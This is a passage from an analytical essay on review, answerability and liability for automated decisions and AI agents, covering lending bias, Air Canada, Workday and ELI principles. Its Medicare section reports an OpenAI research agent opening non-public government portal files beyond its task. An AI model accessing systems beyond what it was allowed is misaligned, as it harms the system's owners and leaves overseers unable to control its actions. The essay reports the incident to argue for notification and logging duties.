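Different kinds of review find different errors. A person can check a decision before it takes effect or after someone complains. An organisation can also audit a sample of past cases or monitor statistics for the whole system.

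| Form of review | Errors it finds best | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the act | Visible faults in one case, in time to prevent harm | Missing facts; patterns across cases |
| After a complaint | Mistakes the affected person can point out | Errors nobody reports; harm that is already irreversible |
| Audit of a sample | Common faults, and how common they are | Rare faults; small differences between groups |
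| Monitoring the whole system | Sudden changes; bias between groups | Why one particular person was refused |

Green objects that review after a complaint puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to challenge it. An audit avoids this problem because the organisation chooses which files to review. The organisation can also give the auditor an hour for each file and withhold the system's answer until she has reached her own.

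Some bias can't be detected by reviewing cases one at a time. Suppose a lender's model refuses 200 of 1,000 men and 260 of 1,000 women with similar incomes and debts. Each woman's refusal comes with a plausible reason, such as a short credit history or a recent move. A reviewer could read all 260 refusals without finding an obvious mistake, and nobody could say which 60 women would have received a loan if the model had treated both groups alike.

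The problem is visible in the totals, because a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. An audit of 50 men and 50 women would typically find 10 refused men and 13 refused women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To detect the problem, the lender needs the totals and a record of each applicant's gender. It may have no such record for characteristics such as ethnicity or disability.

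The ICO found that many of the employers had not fully assessed whether their tools produced biased outcomes, though a few carried out regular reviews. It now expects regular testing and monthly bias reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. Drawing on the Joint Research Centre's experiment, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says human oversight is not enough on its own and also recommends continuously monitoring the outcomes of decisions people make with AI.

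The same kind of bias can occur in a household's agent. If the agent buys from a shop that pays the agent's developer a commission, and that shop charges 3% more than its rivals, a £40 order costs an extra £1.20. No household would notice, even if it approved every order. The developer could see the pattern across all its customers, but has little reason to look for it. Anthropic concluded from its February data that overseeing agents effectively will require new ways of monitoring them after release.

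However, monitoring cannot replace the other forms. It might show that a lender refuses too many women, but a refused applicant still needs someone to look at her file.

### What review offers besides accuracy

Much of the evidence against human review concerns whether people predict better when they can overrule a machine. Reviewers who have the same data as the machine often don't. But average accuracy is only one reason for review. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, links oversight to accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination.

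The argument from dignity, discussed earlier in relation to dismissals, supports a conversation with someone who is prepared to change the decision, but not a 14-second check that the applicant never hears about. Blaming the reviewer afterwards does nothing for the applicant's dignity.

The more practical argument is that a review can bring in new facts. In the earlier example, the lender's agent never asked about the applicant's second job. An underwriter with the same file would do the same sum and refuse her again. If he phoned her, he would learn about the extra income and could approve the loan. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, studied credit lending and concluded that human judgement is indispensable to it, particularly in ambiguous cases.

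Averages can hide such corrections. Suppose reviewers reconsider 1,000 refused loan applications and overturn 60 of the refusals, of which 30 were wrong and 30 were right. The number of errors stays the same, so a study of accuracy would show no benefit, although 30 people now have loans that the lender should have offered them and another 30 have loans they may struggle to repay.

The lender could improve on this by recording why reviewers overturned each refusal. If most good reversals followed new evidence, such as a payslip or a corrected debt, and most bad ones followed a hunch, the lender could ask reviewers to rely on new evidence. That would rule out some justified hunches and help only applicants who knew what evidence to send.

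## Which person or organisation must answer for the outcome

Answerability is the duty to explain an outcome, answer questions about it and put it right. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan and sends in a payslip needs someone at the lender who has to read it and reply. This duty can fall on a person or organisation that neither caused the outcome nor did anything wrong.

### What answerability adds

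Suppose a data supplier sends a lender the wrong debts for 300 applicants, and the lender's model refuses them all. The supplier at least partly caused the refusals. If one of its clerks carelessly mixed up two files, that clerk deserves some moral blame. A court might hold the supplier legally liable and order it to compensate the lender. An employee of the lender was supervising the model that week and noticed nothing unusual.

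If a refused applicant asks why, the lender owes her an explanation and a new decision, because she applied to the lender and it used the false debts against her. The lender can pursue the supplier afterwards. Liability alone would not guarantee her an explanation, because companies often settle claims without giving one.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament or professional body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

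This account helps identify arrangements that only look like accountability. When a complaints page just sends an automatic thank-you, no one explains anything. A helpline may explain a refusal well, but the caller cannot impose consequences on the lender, so she also needs a regulator or a court. The household in case B has slightly more power over the company behind its shopping agent because it can cancel its subscription.

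Consequences for the actor do not necessarily help the person it harmed. A regulator might fine the lender £2 million and leave all 300 refusals in place. The definition of answerability used here therefore includes putting the outcome right.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be responsible for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument for this in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

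1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it.
2. The maker of a conventional machine fixes its behaviour in advance. Responsibility therefore falls on the maker, or on an operator who ignores the instructions.
3. A machine that learns can change its behaviour in use, in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
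4. For some of its acts, therefore, nobody meets the condition in step 1.
5. It would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for those acts.

Step 3 is only partly true of the systems discussed here. A lender cannot predict which applicants its model will wrongly refuse, but it can estimate that the model will wrongly refuse about two in a hundred. It can then set money aside for compensation and hire staff to handle complaints.

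The main problem is step 1, which is plausible for moral blame but not for answerability. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on his round, his employer is generally liable, even if it trained him well and no manager was present. This is called vicarious liability. Under strict liability, a person or company is liable even without having been careless. In the UK and the EU, for example, a manufacturer usually has to compensate people injured by a defective product, however careful it was.

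Such rules are justified even when the organisation could not have foreseen the particular accident, because it chose to use the driver or sell the product and profits from doing so. It can also insure itself and is usually better placed than the victim to prevent the next accident. These reasons also apply to a lender that uses a model.

This reply works better for compensation than for explanation, because an organisation can pay for an act it does not understand but cannot explain it. It also offers little to people who want to see someone punished. The philosopher John Danaher calls the lack of a suitable person to punish a "retribution gap".

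### The moral crumple zone

People often blame whoever was closest to the machine when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

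In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that her phone had distracted her. But they also criticised Uber for failing to oversee its backup drivers properly, and cited people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine does nearly all the work.

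If an underwriter has 14 seconds to check each refusal and misses an error, the lender can name her as the person who approved the decision, although the lender set the pace. Under Singapore's framework, both the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable. That is fair to the underwriter only if she answers to the lender for how she used the time and information she had, and the lender answers to the applicant for the decision.

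### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the responsibility gap into a theorem. Their model consists of people and AI agents that influence one another. For each type of outcome, it divides responsibility into shares, subject to four conditions:

- Only members who causally contributed to the outcome get a share.
- No member's share exceeds the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome, given what they knew and did.
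- At least one share is large enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The model gives each AI agent two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy measures how often the agent acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The product of the two scores is the agent's compound autonomy, and *Λ* is the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents that matter for the result.

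Those are the agents in a loop with at least one human. For example, a trader sets limits for an agent, its trades change what a second agent does, and the trader reacts by changing the limits. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of such a loop, and that no member can predict these with a probability above *1 − Λ*. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares can add up to at most

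*n × (1 − Λ)*

In a loop of *n* members, the shares of responsibility they can bear add up to less than 1 whenever *Λ* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, the paper's "accountability horizon". In a loop of three with *Λ* = 0.7, each member can bear at most 30%, which leaves 10% that nobody can bear. More audits would not help unless they also reduced the agents' autonomy. The theorem does not apply where there is no loop, and in the paper's hospital example *Λ* is 0.175, below the threshold of 0.667.

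The result also depends on several other assumptions. Each agent's behaviour must be a mixture of a policy aligned with the human's and a policy of its own, although the paper offers a version with a weaker condition. The feedback in the loop must settle into a single stable result, and the connections between members must stay fixed. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 random groups, but they accept that this tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

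The second condition is hard to accept. Suppose a driver overtakes on a blind bend with a 5% risk of a crash, and he crashes. Most people would consider him entirely responsible, but under this condition he can bear at most 5% of the responsibility. No one is left to bear the other 95%, although the example involves no AI or loop. The paper claims that responsibility can always be allocated where there is no loop, but its conditions seem to conflict here.

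The limit on prediction is also doubtful. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive it from how little information the members have about one another. But if an outcome happens 95% of the time, someone with no information about the agents can still predict it with 95% confidence.

Even if the theorem were sound, it would not apply to strict liability, which drops the second condition. The paper accepts that responsibility for highly autonomous systems can be fully allocated if the first two conditions are dropped. It regards both as necessary for legitimate accountability, but the law on defective products has done without the second for decades.

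Vicarious liability also doesn't require foresight, so the delivery driver's employer can be liable for an accident it did not foresee. But the doctrine is harder to apply to agents, because it usually requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and software cannot commit one in law. Legislators would have to extend the doctrine or treat the agent as the company's tool. Either way, the company can still be linked to the harm because it created the loop by switching the agents on, even if a model of events that starts after the launch omits this.

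### What courts have decided so far

#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. A chatbot there suggested that he could apply for the airline's lower bereavement fare after booking, which the airline did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88, roughly the difference between the fare he paid and the bereavement fare, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man because its chatbot provided inaccurate*.

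The Air Canada case is famous for the claim that a chatbot is a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal chose that wording to summarise what the airline's argument amounted to "in effect", and called it a remarkable submission.

Air Canada lost because it had been negligent. The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that he had relied on the false information and lost money. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won, leaving the passenger to pay for the mistake. Under strict liability, testing would have made no difference to Moffatt's claim. Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision, so judges may follow it but do not have to.

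#### Mobley v. Workday

Workday, an American company, sells software that employers use to manage staff and screen job applicants. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination. Workday denies the claims and says its tools "don't make hiring decisions", according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

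Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She let Mobley pursue claims of disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it to. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that under this law a company acting for an employer is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities such as hiring. Workday's liability therefore does not depend on whether its customers are liable. The ruling concerned only what the applicants had alleged, and no court has found that Workday discriminated.

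The parties are now arguing about whether applicants can sue as a group. Lin provisionally allowed a group claim of age discrimination in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have since joined it. In September 2026 the applicants asked her to certify a much larger class, which could include millions. On 10 November Workday opposed this request and also asked her to break up the existing group, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Workday argues that each employer configures the software differently, and that nobody has shown that its tools evaluated most of the applications. Lin has scheduled a hearing on the larger class for March 2027.

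If Workday succeeds, people in the existing group could still sue individually. Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, reports the applicants' argument that this would be unrealistic because the case is so expensive and complex. Each person would also need to find out which employers had used which tools. Many applicants do not know that employers use AI, and experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest this is one reason there have been so few lawsuits.

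Air Canada argued that its software was responsible, and Workday argues that its customers are. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) describes these as two versions of the same attempt to avoid accountability. This is a little unfair to Workday, since employers do choose their settings and some may ignore its scores, but that would only make the employers answerable too. Similarly, in SCHUFA, the credit agency's score was itself a decision, even though the bank made the refusal.

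### Naming a manager in advance

Mobley has been in court for over three years without a ruling on whether anyone discriminated against him. British financial regulators try to partly settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Their Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019.

Under the regime, a regulator must approve the people who fill a firm's most senior roles, and each of them has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was in charge of that area. It can act against that manager if it shows that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position, even if she did not cause the breach or know about it.

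A failure of ordinary software shows how regulators might assign responsibility for AI. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank got enough evidence that its main supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI developer's word that its lending agent is fair could face the same criticism.

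The regime covers only finance. The manager answers to the regulator, so a refused applicant has no right to question her. She could also be blamed for failures she couldn't prevent if the firm gives her responsibility for a system but no power to switch it off. The test of reasonable steps gives her some protection, because a regulator has to consider what she could have done. The firm also remains liable, so it gains less by blaming her.

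### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

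Documents presented to the Australian parliament in November show who knew what and when, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports. Together with reports of the later hearing, they give this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in eastern Australia) | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
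| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

Nobody in Australia had delegated anything to this agent. OpenAI had developed and deployed it and given it the task, so the company had no supplier or customer to blame. OpenAI had to answer first to Services Australia, which had to find out what the agent had done and secure the portal.

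Services Australia was also answerable. It had not noticed the agent in June, and the news took nine days after OpenAI's email to reach the Prime Minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The people insured by Medicare could expect an account of both failures through their parliament. If the agent had opened patient records, each of those patients would have had a strong claim to be told individually.

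Bovens holds that a forum must be able to ask questions, but Australia could not ask about an incident it had not heard of. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. Answerability therefore has to begin with a duty to notify the people affected when they have no dealings with the agent's operator.

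Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but he now thinks it is better to give notice with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to technical staff instead of ministers. Early notice will produce some false alarms, but during the four weeks between OpenAI's record and its email, the portal stayed online with a weakness its operator did not know about.

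OpenAI had to explain itself and face questions at the hearing, but the consequences were less certain. The government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to require companies to report such incidents. OpenAI said it would welcome a reporting requirement.

### Records that make an answer possible

After the notification, Services Australia went through its own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. Without them, it would have had to take the company's word. An organisation that uses a model or an agent needs records that answer at least these questions:

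| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| What was the system supposed to do? | Its instructions and limits, and who set them |
| Which system was it? | The version of the model, its tools and its settings on that day |
| What information did it have? | The data it used, with their sources |
| What did it do? | Each action, with the time and the permission behind it |
| Did anyone check it? | The reviewer's name, what she saw, how long she took and whether she could change the result |
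| Who answers for it? | The person or team responsible on that date |

Organisations' records often omit much about how decisions were checked. Montgomery points out that a log may record a human approval without recording whether the person had any practical alternative. If the lender's log also shows that an underwriter approved 240 refusals in an hour, it is harder to blame her alone for the error in one of them.

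The agent should not be able to edit these records, and someone must be able to search them. In the week before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI said it was using around 7,000 processors to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. A lender that stores every step of its agent's work but cannot find one applicant's file would struggle to answer that applicant within a month.

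Records also have to last as long as people may need them. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, which could run out before an applicant has found a lawyer. American lenders must generally keep the records of a consumer's credit application for 25 months after telling her their decision. But logs of this kind contain bank statements and private messages, so keeping them longer exposes more people if someone steals them. A lender could reduce the risk by deleting most of the raw data after a year but keeping the files of anyone who has complained.

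### Dividing the duties

Several organisations usually contribute to an outcome, and each can do things the others cannot. The developer can test the model, document its limits and warn customers about faults. The deployer chooses the purpose and permissions, keeps the logs and deals with the people affected. The user sets the goal and the spending limit, and can report mistakes.

It makes sense to give each duty to whoever can perform it, but an affected person should not have to work out who that is. Suppose a developer's update makes a lending agent misread Irish bank statements and refuse an applicant, who loses £900 as a result. The lender should explain the refusal, reconsider it and pay her the £900, whether or not she knows about the update. It can then claim the money back from the developer. But if the developer had warned the lender in March and the lender did nothing until June,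 the lender should bear the loss.

This arrangement fails her if the lender goes bankrupt. It also places too much liability on a small lender whose contract excludes all liability for the developer. Legislators could let her claim the full amount from either company, as courts already do in some cases where several defendants cause one harm. Developers would object that they would then pay for settings they did not choose, which resembles Workday's argument about its customers. A compromise would make the developer answer for faults that affect all its customers, and the deployer for its own settings. Often only the developer can detect faults that affect all customers, because each lender sees only its own applicants.

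In case B the fishmonger would turn to the household first, because it is the buyer. The household can fairly answer for the goal and the limits it chose, but it cannot know how the agent reads recipes. The company that runs the service has to explain that.

Someone who downloads a free model and runs an agent on her own computer is both deployer and user, so she has no such company to turn to. If her agent ordered forty kilos of fish, she might well have to pay for it, but she probably could not explain why the agent had ordered it.

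## The case for and against one set of principles

A bank that runs a scoring model and a household that runs a shopping agent have both let software do something they could have done themselves. The argument for common rules starts from this similarity and has four premises:

1. In both practices, someone hands a power to a machine.
2. The reasons for restraint arise from handing over the power, whatever technique the machine uses.
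3. The principles of scope, authority, reversibility and answerability deal with those reasons.
4. Separate rules leave gaps that a deployer can use by changing its technique.

If all four hold, legislators should apply the same four principles to both. Each premise faces at least one serious objection.

### Whether a fixed rule takes over any power

Some lawyers already describe automated decisions as delegation. *An Introduction to Automated Decision-Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation*, for example, deals with software that supports decisions by public bodies under EU law. A critic could reply that the lender in case A delegates nothing. Suppose its credit committee sets the cut-off at 600 points in January, and in June the software refuses an applicant who scores 585. The committee exercised all the discretion when it set the cut-off, and the software only compared the applicant's score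 with it, much as a ticket barrier checks whether a ticket has expired.

The critic is right about discretion, but the lender also hands over the act of issuing the refusal. An underwriter who had to follow the 600-point rule would have had no discretion either, but the refusal would have taken effect only when she issued it, and she might have noticed that the file belonged to someone else. Case A also involves more than a fixed rule, because the model learned from data how many points to deduct for an unpaid phone bill, and nobody on the committee chose that number.

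The first premise therefore holds if "power" means the ability to make an outcome count. That power comes with much more choice for the household's agent than for the lender's formula, so the household has to set many more limits than the lender does.

### Duties that exist without any delegation

Some people who write about agents support the second premise. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, argue that the law should give more weight to who delegated authority to a system than to whether a human is nominally in the loop. They think legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior human review.

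But some duties don't depend on delegation. A lender who delegates nothing and reads every application herself still wrongs applicants if she rejects everyone with a foreign surname. The law on equal treatment restrains her, and it applies because she has power over other people. Public bodies also owe people due process, such as a fair chance to be heard, whoever or whatever makes the decision.

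A delegator's consent cannot settle these matters. A household may accept the risk that its agent buys the wrong detergent, since the household pays for it. A lender may accept the risk of losing profit by turning away a good customer, but it cannot accept the risk of discrimination on that customer's behalf. The same problem can arise in case B, for instance when a household's agent rejects candidates for a nanny job.

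The best reply is that these duties do come first, and that nobody can delegate a power without its duties. A lender that may not discriminate in person may not discriminate through software either. Delegation makes such a duty more likely to go unperformed, because the lender can blame the model, and its supplier can blame the lender's settings. The law then needs extra rules to ensure that someone performs the duty.

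### The European Law Institute's principles

The European Law Institute (ELI), a non-profit organisation that drafts proposals for European law, took much the same approach in twelve principles it published in 2022. *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, 2022) defines automated decision-making as a computational process that generates outputs such as decisions, ratings or recommendations from data, given pre-defined objectives. The definition covers fixed algorithms as well as AI. Most of the principles address the "operator", whoever benefits from using the system in a business or profession and controls its risks. Public authorities can be operators too.

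The principles are not law. They appeared in a series of short "innovation papers", which may be tentative and need not be based on comprehensive research, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Innovation Paper on Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU*.

#### The same law as for a human decision

Principle 1 requires a system to comply with the laws that would apply to an equivalent system without automation. One of the paper's examples is software that enforces court orders by finding a debtor's bank accounts and seizing the money. Debtors have exemptions and a period in which to challenge the order. If the software cannot assess the exemptions, it has to wait until that period ends.

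The principle also helps operators, because a compliant system needs no special permission. For instance, a delivery platform may let software assign work if the software complies with rules on working hours and with collective agreements.

It is harder to apply when there is no human equivalent. In another of the paper's examples, an insurer's app follows applicants on social media and predicts their future health from their activity. No insurer ever employed enough people to do this for every applicant, so older rules may offer little guidance on it.

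#### Legal effect and attribution

Principle 2 generally prohibits denying an automated decision legal effect solely because it is automated. If software shortlists bidders for a contract according to the terms of the tender, the shortlist is as valid as one drawn up by a committee. Legislators can make exceptions. The paper mentions the EU's Digital Services Act, which bars online platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone.

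Principle 3 attributes each decision to the operator, even if another company wrote the software or supplied the data. The operator may still try to prove an excusable mistake, such as a system failure that occurred despite proper care. In *Pintarich*, the Australian case about a computer-generated tax letter, the tax office would probably have had to try to prove such a mistake. It could not have relied only on the fact that no officer had made up his mind.

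Attributing a decision to someone does not settle who must compensate for the damage it causes. Principle 7 places the risk of damage on the operator, but Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell would make operators strictly liable only for high-risk systems. For other systems, they would be liable only if they were at fault.

The principles also deal with reversibility. Principle 8 calls for a way to challenge a decision before it takes effect if it could do irreversible damage. The paper describes a platform that closes an artist's account after more than two infringements in a week and deletes all her work. Without the account, she cannot reach the complaints page. Principle 10 adds human review on request for selected significant decisions, and irreversibility is one of the grounds for selecting them. No principle deals with scope as such.

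#### How far the principles cover agents

The principles fit the lender's agent in case C well. The lender is the operator, and the refusal counts as the lender's own. The lender must obey the same credit and equality law as a lender with human underwriters, no matter how many steps the agent took.

The principles fit Case B badly. They exclude purely personal activities, so the household cannot be the operator. The obvious candidate is the company behind the shopping service, which controls the system and profits from it. But Principle 3 would then attribute the agent's orders to the company and make it the buyer of forty kilos of fish, a result neither the household nor the fishmonger intended. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's slides, *ELI Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making*, show a consumer with an algorithmic agent and label her "Principal?". The principles also contain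 nothing about agents that appoint other agents, or about withdrawing an agent's authority.

ELI has since dealt with such agents separately. It first checked whether EU consumer law could handle automated contracts. The European Law Institute's *ELI Provides Framework on the Use of Automated Decision Making* reports that the directives it reviewed were almost "ADM ready" and needed mostly minor adjustments. The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) reports that ELI still adopted 25 model articles in April 2025 on "digital assistants", AI applications that make contracts for consumers.

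Two of these articles address the problem in case B. Article 6 keeps the consumer in control, for example by requiring the assistant to wait for her confirmation or give her a chance to object. Article 22 (unrelated to Article 22 of the GDPR) limits how far an assistant's actions bind the consumer when she could not reasonably have expected them. The household might then not have to pay for the fish.

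The law professor Sophia Tang worries that this is unfair to traders, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). The rules do include a chapter on suppliers' liability to third parties, so the fishmonger may be able to claim from a supplier instead. Tang also doubts that treating assistants as "tools" differs from treating them as agents, since the rules give them many features of agency. At the same event, Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some provisions might be too rigid and hold back innovation.

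The European Law Institute (ELI) kept its general principles when it wrote these rules. *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* dates the start of the project to March 2022, two months before the general principles came out, and lists Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell among its reporters. The rules are better understood as an addition to the principles. General principles were enough to establish whose decision a loan refusal is, but agents that shop for consumers needed rules of their own.

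### Whether the technique matters after all

The second premise faces another objection. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that regulators hold organisations responsible on the assumption that people control the technology they use. An AI system that makes and carries out decisions by itself can undermine that assumption, so the technique seems to matter.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, develops this concern in more detail. He asks what evidence different kinds of system leave behind for someone who later wants to reconstruct a decision. In his framework, a complete record has six parts:

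- the context of the decision;
- its logic;
- the boundary between one outcome and another;
- signs of its quality;
- any override or escalation;
- its timing.

For each kind of system, he judged whether its design produces each part automatically. A part that needs extra tools or logging counts only as partly available. The table also shows his alternative calculation, which gives each of those parts half a point.

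| Kind of system | Parts produced by design | Score | Score with half points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Learned model combined with rules | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Learned model with human oversight | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Several AI agents working together | 0 of 6 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Case A, which uses a learned score and a fixed cut-off, belongs in the second row. A model combined with rules does better than a model with a human overseer because the rule's exact threshold is on record, while a reviewer can overrule the model for reasons nobody writes down.

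#### What failed with agents

When Solozobov tried to extend his framework to agents, it failed in three ways. First, there was no single decision to record, because one agent splits a goal into tasks and passes them to others, which may pass them on again. Second, the evidence was scattered across the agents' separate logs, with different formats and no common reference number. Such logs may record that an agent made a payment but not why it was allowed to. Third, responsibility was unclear, because the agent in charge had no access to the others' reasoning, and the others lacked the wider context.

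He proposes linking the agents' records, assembling them into one file and noting what each agent was authorised to do. In his view, this would make four of the six parts at least partly available. The other two, the logic and the boundary between outcomes, would remain unavailable because they depend on the underlying models' internal workings.

The remedy also requires every agent to cooperate. In the Edinburgh example, the household's trip agent could record its request for a refundable room for up to £230. But if another company ran the hotel agent, that company might refuse to disclose why the agent chose that hotel.

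The numbers deserve little weight. Solozobov is an independent researcher who applied a framework from his own earlier papers, made all 24 ratings himself and tested no real systems. The zero for agents partly reflects his strict standard, since developers can and do add logs. It also applies only to groups of agents built on large general-purpose models, so a single shopping agent with narrow permissions might do better. The order of the four is more believable, and it stays the same when he changes the scoring.

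For the second premise, this means that the technique affects how hard a duty is to perform, and sometimes whether an organisation can perform it at all, but not whether the duty exists. If a lender uses three cooperating agents and cannot reconstruct why they refused an applicant, it still owes her an explanation, which is a good reason not to use them for refusals. Solozobov also notes that strict liability requires evidence only of what happened and what caused it, so her claim for compensation under such a rule could proceed without a complete record.

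### What the four principles leave out

Suppose a lender limits its model to personal loans, has clear legal authority to use it, reconsiders every contested refusal within three days and names a director who is accountable for the model. The four principles alone would not prohibit the model from refusing 26% of women but 20% of men with similar finances, relying on income figures from two years ago, or using data about which medicines applicants buy.

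Rules on automated decisions do not reliably fill the gap. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) finds it unclear how far the GDPR's limits on sensitive data apply when a system uses harmless data that stands in for race, such as a postcode. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that authorities and courts hardly ever applied the provision that preceded the GDPR's Article 22.

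Good records do not guarantee accurate data either. Solozobov gives the example of a payment that would get a fraud risk score of 0.85 with correct data but gets 0.62 because the data is out of date. That score is below the threshold for review, so nobody checks the payment. The record is a complete account of what the system received, but the decision is wrong.

A defender of the four principles could answer that authority covers all of this, because the law limits what a delegate may do and a discriminatory refusal therefore exceeds the lender's authority. That is correct, but the test for discrimination would still come entirely from equality law. It is clearer to say that the four principles deal with delegation and leave equality, accuracy and privacy to other rules, as ELI's first principle does.

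#### Disputes about how to apply them

Broad principles may also just shift disagreements to how the principles apply. Nearly everyone can accept that a person should approve irreversible actions, but still disagree about whether a card payment is irreversible.

Such arguments can last for years. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, had applied for more than five years before the Court of Justice ruled, in SCHUFA, on what counts as a decision.

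The best reply is that courts have made equally vague standards workable. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and judges have worked out over many cases what that means for drivers, doctors and employers. A broad principle can also make disputes more useful. The household cares more about getting its refund in time than about whether its shopping assistant meets the definition of an agent.

An applicant who is about to lose a house cannot wait five and a half years for a definition. Broad principles therefore need deadlines and thresholds, which will differ between loans and groceries.

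### Whether deployers can escape by changing technique

The fourth premise is partly a factual claim, and there are some real examples of it. The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, used a tool to sort visa applications. When campaigners challenged it, the ministry argued that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", according to *When is a decision automated*. But an applicant whose case went into a slower or stricter queue might reasonably have thought that the software had made a decision about them. In August 2020, before a court could hear the case, the ministry promised to stop using the tool and review it.

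*The European Union general data protection regulation* similarly observes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgement and so seems to fall outside Article 22. A chain of systems can cause the same difficulty. In an example from *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), someone shares information with a chatbot for personal support, and an insurer later uses it in a decision about her. The chatbot's operator assesses how securely it stores the chatbot's notes, and the insurer assesses its own software. Neither assessment would reveal the problem, which arises only when the two systems are combined.

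However, the law has closed some of these gaps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the SCHUFA judgment brings many AI scoring services under Article 22 even when a human elsewhere nominally makes the decision. American lenders must give reasons for a refusal regardless of how they reached it, so they can't avoid this duty by changing their software.

A lender also probably couldn't escape much regulation by replacing its model with an agent. Both would make solely automated decisions under the GDPR, and both would count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act if they assessed creditworthiness. The lender might gain more by replacing a learned model with rules written by its staff, because the act may not treat those rules as AI. It could also have an employee give token approval to the results. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the UK now permits most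 automated predictions about consumer credit by default. Token approval there would therefore only spare the lender from having to provide the safeguards.

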